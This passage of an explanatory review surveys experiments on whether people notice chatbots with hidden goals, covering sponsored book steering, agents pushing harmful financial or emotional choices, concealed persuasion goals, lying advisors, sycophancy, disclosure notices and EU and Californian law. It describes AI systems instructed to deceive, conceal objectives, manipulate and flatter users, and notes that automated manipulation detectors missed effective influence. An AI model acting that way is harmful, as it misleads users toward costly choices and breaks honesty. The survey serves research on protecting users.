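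The 80 per cent figure has a weakness, though. People may have noticed the steering because the chatbot pushed one book too hard, in which case they knew the product before they suspected anything. Those who noticed nothing might have done much worse if asked to guess the product. Asking every participant to name the product most likely to be sponsored would have tested this.

The question about steering also came after the conversation and could itself have prompted participants to think about steering. Most people still said no. They may not have been suspicious during the conversation, or they may have noticed the enthusiasm and thought it was honest. Street's account would also explain the result if participants expected a book assistant to be neutral.

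### What the labels reveal

The labelled version is a harder test for truth-default theory. Its participants received a warning, one of Levine's triggers, before they started, and every promoted book carried a label. If people miss steering only because the possibility has not occurred to them, most of these participants should have noticed it. The share who did rose from 22.3 to 39.9 per cent, but three in five still reported no steering by a chatbot that they had been told would promote products.

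Some participants may have understood the question differently. A person might not call a clearly labelled advertisement biased, because nobody has hidden anything. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed which books had labels but did not connect this to the way the chatbot argued. The chatbot praised the labelled books most and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

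The dollar offer gives some support to their suggestion. People who had fully taken in the labels should have learned little from the later explanation, yet the share keeping their book fell about as much with labels (5.0 points) as without (5.2 points). But only 23 people with labels and 26 without switched from the book to the dollar, and participants also first learned from the explanation that the experiment was about manipulation by AI.

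A defender of truth-default theory can reply that the warning was too weak to pass the threshold for suspicion, or that suspicion had faded by the time the chatbot made its recommendations. The experiment cannot confirm or rule out either reply, because the threshold is unspecified. It does count against the simpler idea that mentioning a danger is enough to make people watchful.

The labels' effect on choices is also compatible with noticing the promotion giving complete protection against it, so it does not show that people noticed and went along anyway. Labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. If noticing gave complete protection, so that everyone who noticed chose a sponsored book only 20 per cent of the time, those who did not notice must have chosen one about 73 per cent of the time without labels. If that rate stayed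 the same with labels, the overall share would have fallen by only about 9 points, because so few additional people noticed. That is well within the confidence interval, which runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8.

Other evidence suggests that noticing a chatbot's steering only partly protects people from it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering their purchases still often chose the promoted option. Choosing it may be reasonable if the product seems good enough, which is another reason to measure suspicion and choice separately.

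### Worse choices about money and relationships

A chatbot that steers a reader to a random popular novel does little harm. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used scenarios in which the chatbot's preferred option was bad for the user. Each of 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as conflicts with other people. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying too much, buying a product that makes the buyer dependent on it, or responding to a conflict with self-blame.

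Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with an AI agent. A neutral agent tried to help the participants. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt and diversion.

| Decision | Agent | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned ulterior motives unprompted |
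|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| | Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| | Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| | Hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| | Hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The paper reports two of the financial figures inconsistently. Its abstract gives 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent for the agent with only a hidden goal. The gap between the two agents is large with either set of figures (26 or 33 points).

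People also switched to harmful options after talking to the neutral agent, especially in financial scenarios, so a bad choice after talking to a chatbot is poor evidence that the chatbot had a hidden goal. An agent instructed only to pursue the goal found its own ways to do it, and adding a list of tactics made no detectable difference to how many people switched.

Sabour and colleagues asked for feedback without asking about motives, so the last column is more direct evidence about the default state than the bookshop results are. Most people who had talked to a manipulative agent did not mention its motives. Those who did were nearly always right in the financial scenarios, where no one accused the neutral agent. The tactics seem to have made the agent more conspicuous but no more effective. In the emotional scenarios, the differences in suspicion could be due to chance.

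Each group had only about 39 people, and someone can suspect an agent without mentioning it in a feedback form. Still, in two quite different experiments, few people became suspicious, but those who did had usually noticed something real.

### Hidden goals in everyday advice

Users sometimes come to a chatbot without a decision to make, perhaps to ask whether mental health apps work or to say that they feel lonely. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied such conversations with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. They treat an influence as hidden when a system pursues an undisclosed objective that the user has not agreed to and "has no reason to suspect".

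Each participant picked a question they might ask, then rated a related belief from 0 to 100. For "Should I start investing?", the belief was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the belief again. Depending on the group, the model had no hidden goal, a harmful one or a benevolent one. With the lonely user, the harmful goal was to make the person more dependent on the chatbot, and the benevolent goal was to offer support while leaving them free to seek it elsewhere. In some groups, the model also had details of the participant's personality and values.

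Shen and colleagues applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts, to test whether they identify the conversations that change people's minds. The scores did not correlate with how far participants' beliefs moved. Language models asked to predict the movement directly did better. Their predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual movement, and so accounted for roughly 9 to 25 per cent of the variation.

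A plain conversation may therefore have more effect than one full of flattery, which agrees with Sabour and colleagues' finding that added tactics did not change more decisions. Watching for a manipulative tone may thus do little to protect users. However, Shen and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of its direction. A tactic that won over people who would otherwise have moved away from the chatbot's goal could leave that measure unchanged, so the result does not prove that the tactics are useless.

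The changes in belief were short-term, as Smith, Rogers and colleagues note in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes a warning interface based on the same list of tactics. A second run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people produced changes of almost the same size, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4o.

### How readily people follow ordinary advice

A hidden goal matters more if people act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether they do. British participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, they said whether they had followed its advice.

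One version of the paper reports 2,302 participants. Among those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the same paper but give a sample of 6,474 and a figure of up to 79 per cent, apparently from a later version. In both accounts, the share was above 60 per cent even for high-stakes advice.

These figures measure whether people followed the chatbot's advice, and the trial did not study deception. The chatbot had no hidden goal, and a filter replaced potentially harmful replies (about one in 1,100) before anyone saw them, so following its advice may have been sensible. Because the trial included no misleading advice for comparison, it cannot show whether people would have followed bad advice less often.

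The percentages probably overstate the chatbot's influence as well. In a control group that chatted about hobbies, 59.5 per cent said they had followed its advice, so discussing a personal problem added about 16 points. All the answers were self-reported, and some people may have counted things they were going to do anyway.

The trial shows that a misleading chatbot might meet little resistance. Luettgau and colleagues told participants that the advice came from an AI and should be treated with caution, but most still reported following it. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. A company with a hidden goal would often already have such details.

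### Longer relationships, larger stakes and warier users

In all these experiments, people talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for a single session. The bookshop task took a median of 11 minutes, including the surveys. Someone who has confided in a companion app for a year may trust it more, or may have learned how it behaves. Sabour and colleagues found that participants tended to make worse choices in later emotional scenarios than in earlier ones, which hints at growing trust, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

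The stakes were also low. The financial decisions were imaginary, and the researchers had screened out people whose health made them vulnerable to distress. People might be more careful with their savings, but they may not always recognise a costly recommendation. Suppose an assistant steers a customer to an investment fund that charges half a percentage point more each year than an equivalent one. The customer would see only two small percentages, if the assistant mentioned them at all, but on £10,000 growing at 5 per cent before the extra charge, the difference after 30 years is nearly £5,800.

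Apart from those who saw the bookshop's warning, few participants had a particular reason to doubt the chatbot. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in general to take part in studies involving deception, which could have made them more alert than ordinary shoppers. But ordinary shoppers may know a retailer's reputation or have bought something bad on its advice before. They can also look elsewhere, which the bookshop's rules discouraged. Salvi and colleagues expect people to notice steering more often as they become aware that chatbots carry advertising. Repeating the experiment with customers who had already caught an assistant promoting something would test whether that awareness helps them recognise the next attempt.

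## Whether repeated use teaches people whom to trust

Someone who asks the same shopping assistant for advice every month might start to ignore its recommendations if they keep turning out badly, even without ever catching it in a lie. Jones and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments to test whether people learn from experience this way. Each participant dealt with the same advisor five times.

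### Five conversations with one advisor

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. Many of the answers were counterintuitive. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. In the first two experiments, students got 49 per cent right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

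Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the advisor established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

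The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, with permission to lie. The instructions for these conversations called it "an advisor" and did not reveal that it was an AI or that it had a position to defend. They told participants that it might be wrong and to think critically about what it said. In the fourth experiment, 94 per cent of those who had talked to GPT-5 guessed afterwards that it was an AI.

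Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many switched to the advisor's answer on the final question.

| Experiment | Original answer to the final question | Correct answers shown | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
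| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human advisor | Confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Students who got no feedback followed an advisor that had argued for four wrong answers in a row about as readily as one that had argued for four right ones. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed in other ways. The third ruled this out by assigning feedback at random, and the result was the same.

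Even with feedback, people only partly learned whom to trust. In the first experiment, 61 per cent switched to the answer of an advisor they had just seen fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 40 per cent would have switched anyway because they were unsure.

Half of the participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line message, introduced as a hint from an experimental AI assistant, that gave the supposedly correct answer. These hints persuaded 17 per cent of people on the final question, compared with 42 per cent for conversations. Among people given feedback, 25 per cent followed hints that had always been right and 6 per cent followed hints that had always been wrong. People therefore adjusted to the advisor's record even without a conversation to build rapport, which suggests that they were learning how well its answers predicted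 the truth.

### Doubting an advisor and doubting a message

Feedback clearly taught people which advisor to doubt, but it did much less to teach them which messages to doubt. On the final question of the first experiment, participants accepted false claims about as often as true ones (82 and 76 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance). Their answers were right 51 per cent of the time before the conversation about that question and 47 per cent after it.

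Good experiences also made people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, the advisor always argued for a false answer on the final question. When it had been right until then, 67 per cent of participants who had seen proof of its accuracy gave up a correct answer they had been confident in, compared with 38 per cent of those who had seen no proof. An assistant like the retailer's, which misleads customers only about products, would gain their trust whenever a parcel arrived on time, and they might extend that trust to its recommendations.

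### Whether trust is lost or earned

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 83 per cent of participants adopted GPT-5's answer the first time it disagreed with them. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the advisor more as it proved reliable. In the second experiment, where students got no feedback, reliance neither rose nor fell systematically over the conversations. The researchers conclude that people's trust in these systems starts high and is "lost rather than gained". Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that human advisors also lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

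The conclusion is a little too strong, because trust did grow where it was not already near its maximum, as in the rise from 38 to 67 per cent. The planned comparison in the fourth experiment found no significant growth, but the advisor had argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added later, found that a good record raised GPT-5's success from 74 to 90 per cent.

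High initial trust fits truth-default theory. When the advice is wrong, seeing the correct answer is a strong trigger for suspicion because it shows that the message conflicts with the facts. The results also fit Street's account, if people expect advisors to be right and revise that expectation when they see errors. All the participants had heard that the advisor could be wrong, so the experiments can't show what effect that warning had. The warning evidently did not enable students to tell a good advisor from a bad one by themselves.

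Yet the students did not believe everything. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the advisor accepted its answer 83 per cent of the time if it was always right and 53 per cent if it was always wrong. This gap reflects the advantage that truth has when people already feel sure of their answer. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimate that arguing for the truth made the AI about 17 percentage points more successful with people who were 90 per cent confident, but only about 1 point with people who were 50 per cent confident. Nearly all of the difference arose because people who were confident and right resisted false arguments better.

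Bare hints showed no such truth advantage, so something in the conversations must have exposed the false answers. Sometimes the model conceded. GPT-4.5 did so in 54 per cent of conversations in which it had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5. But the link between confidence and the truth advantage remained when the researchers excluded concessions.

By the final question, students who had rejected a false claim from the advisor trusted it as much as the other participants did. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. That caution was reasonable, because 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

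### Mistaken or misleading

After the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the advisor had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. Those whose advisor had always been wrong gave average ratings of 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction. Those whose advisor had been right half the time gave an average of 4.9 for both. Participants could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the advisor was ignorant or working against them.

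Participants could agree with both explanations, and a rating of 5.9 shows considerable suspicion. But the second question itself mentioned deliberate deception, so it is unclear how many had thought of it earlier. They did have a clue, since an advisor guessing between two options each time would have only a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong four times in a row. A customer who blames bad laptop advice on the assistant's ignorance might give it more details or wait for a better version. Neither would help if the retailer had told the assistant to push expensive models.

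People did not always act on their suspicions. Participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its advice on the final question. In the third experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong advisor as more deceptive than the always-right one, but did not follow its advice significantly less often.

### Human advisors

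The fourth experiment recruited American adults online and gave some of them another participant as an advisor. Across all five conversations, people's final answers matched GPT-5's 83 per cent of the time and the human advisor's 65 per cent of the time. A belief that machines are more trustworthy does not explain the gap, because 53 per cent of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI, and this made little difference to whether they followed the advice.

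The quality of the arguments is a better explanation. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and the humans were strangers who often knew no more than the person they were advising. Experts might have done much better. Even when arguing for the right answer, the humans made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. For example, one said that the helium in a balloon makes it "defy gravity".

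A record of being right significantly helped GPT-5 but not the human advisors. Participants noticed that some human advisors had been wrong less often, but did not rate them as significantly more reliable. Jones and colleagues suggest this may be because people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, or because the humans' poor explanations offset the benefit of their correct answers.

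### Why people learned without feedback in earlier studies

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people to judge 500 times which of two boxes shown briefly on a screen contained more dots. Four computer-generated advisors took turns commenting, two of them right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. The more accurate advisors had more influence, even on participants who never learned whether individual answers were correct.

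Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people use agreement as a substitute for feedback, giving it more weight when they are confident. If a participant is right with probability a, an advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two options:

share of questions on which they agree = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Participants got about 70 per cent of the dot judgements right. An advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time would therefore agree with them on 62 per cent of trials, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time on 54 per cent. That gap is small, but people can detect it over hundreds of trials.

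Jones and colleagues' design removed this clue. Each participant had been right about exactly half of the first four questions, so a was 0.5. At that value, the formula gives 50 per cent agreement however good the advisor is. Participants were also confident in their wrong answers, so weighting confident answers more heavily would not have helped. The researchers add that a choice between two options reveals less about an advisor than a numerical estimate, which can be far off, and that an advisor who can talk may explain away an answer that seems implausible. Five conversations also leave much less time to learn than 500 trials.

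Ordinary chatbot use may be closer to Jones and colleagues' experiments, because people often ask about things they don't know. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, found that learning without feedback disappeared in a harder task. Participants had to say whether historical events happened before or after a given date, and got 59 per cent right. Without feedback, they showed no preference for the more accurate of two advisors after 15 questions with each. With feedback, participants chose the more accurate advisor 67 per cent of the time.

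Relying on agreement also rewards sycophancy. When Pescetelli and Yeung varied agreement separately from accuracy, participants without feedback rated the advisors who agreed with them as more competent, regardless of accuracy. When Jaquiery and Yeung made people choose between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one, people chose the accurate advisor 83 per cent of the time with feedback, but their choices were split almost evenly without it.

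### Where feedback could come from

Some products could provide feedback fairly easily. A programming assistant can run the code it writes, and a tutoring program can compare its explanations with an answer key. A shop could ask buyers a month later how long their laptop's battery lasts, then show the results beside the assistant's claims. An employer could slip questions with known answers into the work its staff do with a chatbot and reveal the answers afterwards.

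Such feedback would have to be specific to a topic. If 100 of 1,000 questions are about products, and the retailer's assistant misleads customers on all of those and no others, a customer who sees the truth about 20 answers chosen at random has a 12 per cent chance of seeing none about products. On average, the customer would see two errors and might conclude that the assistant is right nine times in ten, which would be a poor reason to follow its next product recommendation. Listing the results by topic would expose the problem. But the retailer has no reason to publish that list, so someone else should provide the feedback.

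*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that people can often check a chatbot's facts quickly against other sources, whereas users of many professional decision-support systems have no practical way to check when they make a decision. But fact-checking would have done little to expose the bookshop chatbots, which relied largely on selection and emphasis.

For many questions, people learn the right answer late or never. It may take decades to discover that an investment was poor. Someone who gets no interviews after a chatbot rewrites their CV cannot tell whether the CV was to blame. No one can know for certain whether a different apology would have saved a friendship. Jones and colleagues' participants got immediate and authoritative answers, so the results probably overstate how much people can learn from the slower, more ambiguous feedback of ordinary life.

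### Whether heavy users judge better

The students in the experiments without feedback talked to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Each conversation lasted little more than a minute, and the students had no money at stake. The adults in the fourth experiment all received feedback. Months of real use might teach people more. Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive over their ten-question quiz, while human persuaders did not, and they attribute this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. But about half of Claude's arguments were for the correct answer, so part of the decline may have been general wariness.

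Evidence from everyday use is mixed. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more, though trust could also lead to more use. In interviews, novices said that experience had made them more critical. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) observed students using ChatGPT for quizzes and found that they had little trust in it and did not generally overrely on it, but they rarely changed their approach effectively during the study.

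*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and gives more cause for concern. Their confidence in AI-assisted solutions to one complex problem rose from 63.6 to 93.8 per cent, without a matching improvement in their own ability to solve such problems. Users' accounts of their own habits may not settle the question, because some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified everything but accepted the chatbot's summaries uncritically.

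Knowing a field may not be enough either. Jones and colleagues' participants were more accurate in subjects they said they had studied, but they were no harder to persuade there. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, perhaps because they were more willing to work through the advisor's arguments.

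## Labels and warnings given in advance

Experience seldom teaches people which chatbots to doubt, so companies and regulators often rely on notices at the start of a conversation. An identity disclosure tells users only that they are talking to an AI. An error warning adds that the AI can be wrong. A behaviour warning describes something the AI tends to do, such as flattering people. An intent disclosure describes what someone has instructed the AI to make users think or do.

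Truth-default theory gives a reason to expect different results from each, because they supply different triggers for suspicion.

| Notice | Example | Trigger it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | None, unless the user already associates AI with deception |
| Error warning | "This chatbot may make mistakes" | A third party's warning, but about mistakes, not deception |
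| Behaviour warning | "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | A third party's warning about misleading messages |
| Intent disclosure | "This AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" | A third party's warning and an apparent motive |

Warnings that an AI can make mistakes are the most familiar kind, but there is little evidence about their effects. Jones et al. and Luettgau et al. gave such a warning to all their participants, so neither experiment shows what difference it made.

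### An AI label that told people nothing new

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an identity disclosure with an intent disclosure. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds. The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The model had instructions to persuade participants with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

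About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third had to spend at least ten seconds on a page that showed the European Union's "AI generated" badge and said their partner was a chatbot. Banners above and below the messages repeated this. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label.

A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that a label has no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, deciding in advance to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as practically none. They ran one test for each direction, and the data ruled out both a reduction and an increase in persuasion of 3.7 points or more. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, they estimated the difference at 0.06 points, with a 90 per cent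 confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. At the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed about a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it. But 98 per cent of those who saw no label also said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, so almost everyone knew this without the label, and 29.5 per cent of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing one. A label could matter more to someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, such as a user of a dating app.

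### Showing people the instructions

The remaining participants saw the same badge and statement, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, part of its instructions and a note that it would use facts and expert opinions. They also read that the chatbot had instructions not to reveal its goal. With this intent disclosure, support rose by only 6.3 points, half as much as with no notice. About a fifth of these participants could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. If the disclosure affected only those who recalled it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

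Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, people learn over their lives what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and use this knowledge to decide how to respond. A customer may take a salesman's compliment on a jacket as information about the jacket until they recognise it as a sales tactic, and then see it more as evidence of the salesman's aims. The customer may still buy the jacket, since recognising a tactic does not oblige anyone to resist it.

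The participants' answers suggest that the disclosure mostly made them aware of persuasion, which can be honest, rather than deception. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, they rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported arguing back more in their heads. More of them also disagreed openly in the chat (15.5 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent). But when asked whether they felt deceived, they answered only 2.02 out of 7 on average, up from 1.74 with the label alone. They seem to have treated the chatbot as an advocate and discounted what it told them, without concluding that it had lied.

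However, even people who saw no notice tended to agree afterwards that their partner had been trying to persuade them (about 4.6 on a 7-point scale), which is unsurprising because the introduction mentioned a campaign. If they knew this during the conversation, knowing the motive gave them little protection, and some other part of the disclosure must have made the difference. That part was plausibly the instruction to conceal the goal, which is evidence of dishonesty as well as of a motive. Alternatively, people may not have thought about persuasion until they were asked about it. The experiment can't settle this, because everyone who received the intent disclosure saw all its parts together.

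### Warnings about flattery

When sycophancy comes from training, there is no hidden instruction to disclose, so the natural substitute is a warning about the behaviour. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested two such warnings with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw one that identified the chatbot as AI. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

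The plain AI label again had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning reliably changed how much people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict.

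Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The evidence supports this well for people's willingness to repair a conflict, at least with the longer warning. Its confidence interval excludes an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest effect the researchers had decided to count as meaningful. The conclusion is less certain for people's sense of being right, which the two warnings reduced by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Those reductions are not much smaller than the 0.11 drop in trust in the chatbot's performance, and their confidence intervals extend to about 0.2, so a modest benefit remains possible.

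However, other findings also suggest that warnings can fail. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who were briefed on dark patterns beforehand reported no more awareness of them than people who were not.

Part of the reason may be emotional. The warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for by the chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general while assuming that they deserved the praise they received.

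A warning also can't supply the perspectives a sycophantic chatbot leaves out. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people were less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a non-sycophantic one. Someone who distrusts the flattering chatbot can disregard its praise, but still hasn't heard the other person's side of the quarrel. They return to their original opinion, which may well be that they did nothing wrong.

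*CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of whether chatbots encourage emotional attachment, describes a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sustained sycophancy can lead even an ideally rational user into a spiral of delusion. In that model, warning users about sycophancy is not enough to prevent this, and neither is stopping the chatbot from inventing facts.

### Why a sponsorship warning did less

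The intent disclosure in the policy experiment worked much better than the warning and "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment, which did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose promoted books. Against a baseline of the 20 per cent of people who would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the warning and labels removed about 14 per cent of the chatbot's influence, with a confidence interval extending up to 37 per cent. The intent disclosure removed about half, with an interval from roughly 35 to 73 per cent. Some of the difference may be chance, but probably not all of it, because the intervals barely overlap. However, choosing a book and rating a policy are very different measures.

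The persuasion knowledge model suggests that the bookshop notices gave participants less new information than those in the policy experiment received, because most shoppers already know that shops promote products. The notices didn't mention that the chatbot would describe the books it wasn't promoting flatly and with caveats. In the policy experiment, participants could read the chatbot's method and its instruction to conceal its goal.

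Having another basis for judgment may matter more. Participants who discounted the chatbot's case for a policy could return to the opinion they had held ten minutes earlier. But readers choosing among unfamiliar novels usually had no earlier opinion, and most of what they knew about the alternatives came from the same chatbot, so even if they distrusted it, they had no better way to choose. If this is right, intent disclosures will help people least on subjects they know least about, unless they can consult another source. A study could test both explanations by showing the bookshop's customers the chatbot's real instructions and giving only some of them access to independent reviews.

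### Doubting sound evidence

A notice that halves a chatbot's influence is an improvement only if people trusted the chatbot too much. In the policy experiment, an automated fact-check rated 95.7 per cent of the chatbot's 12,681 checkable claims as accurate. The intent disclosure therefore led people to give less weight to evidence that was mostly sound. Some caution was reasonable, because the chatbot argued only one side, and accurate facts can mislead if others are left out. But the experiment can't show how much caution was warranted.

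The experiment also didn't compare an honest chatbot with a misleading one, so it can't show whether the disclosure improved discernment. If another chatbot had raised support by 12.6 points with fabricated evidence, and the same disclosure had cut this to 6.3, people would have been as responsive to fabrications as to facts, with or without the disclosure.

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment has the same gap. Every participant talked to a chatbot that took their side, but some had presumably behaved well in the conflict. A warning that made those people doubt themselves would have done harm, and the average across all participants doesn't distinguish them from the people who owed someone an apology.

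*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to a measurably sycophantic model made people more accurate on average on questions with an objectively correct answer. Users who doubted the model so much that they ignored it would have lost that benefit.

Intent disclosures have an advantage over the other notices because they can differ from one chatbot to the next. Every chatbot would carry the same AI label, whether honest or not. If every chatbot also had to display its instructions, a user could see that one was instructed to promote a policy and another to explain both sides. This might help people tell which chatbot to doubt, even if it didn't help them tell which of its sentences to doubt. A proper test would show people accurate disclosures for both kinds of chatbot and measure how much they believe each one.

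### What the law requires

The main legal rules require the notice that had no detectable effect in these two experiments. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, describe the purpose as helping people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning AI only in the terms and conditions is not enough.

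The guidelines go further than a simple label in two ways. A chatbot must disclose that it is an AI when someone asks about its nature, which the commercial models in the romance-scam study failed to do when told to play a human. AI agents that do tasks such as negotiating or making bookings must also disclose whom they are acting for, which gives the other party a clue to the agent's motive but not to its instructions. The rule does not cover a person who reviews a chatbot's replies and sends them on, such as a scammer who pastes in messages from ChatGPT.

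Article 5 of the same Act bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, but it does not require a notice. The closest European model for disclosing intent is Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to carry a label, name their sponsor, and explain how the advertiser used personal data to target them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation does not govern chatbots and propose applying the same logic to them.

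California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. They must repeat the reminder at least every three hours for users they know to be minors. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, a general caution that doesn't describe any particular behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a New York bill on AI companions for minors, S9051B, as an example of growing legislative interest in warning labels.

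### Familiar notices and dishonest ones

Participants in both experiments saw their notice during a single conversation. Someone who uses chatbots every day might see the same banner thousands of times and stop noticing it. Computer security researchers have studied this problem for years, and Smith and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on it by Anderson and colleagues, *From Warning to Wallpaper*. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that their intent disclosure might also lose its effect with repetition.

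Regulators therefore face a trade-off in how often to require notices. According to Levine, suspicion fades if nothing confirms it, so a single notice may wear off before the misleading message arrives, but people may stop noticing frequent ones. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness" and considers one prominent notice enough in most cases, but it expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice and AI companions. No experiment described here followed people for long enough to show how often a reminder should appear.

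Dishonest disclosures are a harder problem, because the company that deploys a chatbot also writes its notice. A retailer that has told its shopping assistant to push expensive laptops could write that the assistant's purpose is to help customers find the right computer. Customers who had learned to rely on intent disclosures might then trust the assistant more than they would without a notice.

Honest companies also have a reason not to disclose their intent. People who saw the intent disclosure in the policy experiment found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label had no such effect. If disclosure were voluntary, honest campaigns would be at a disadvantage, because those that concealed their instructions would keep their full influence.

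Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor would need to see the instructions in force at the time of each conversation, since a company can change them overnight. The auditor would also have to test how the chatbot behaves, because instructions do not reveal habits learned in training, such as sycophancy.

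## Tools that warn during the conversation

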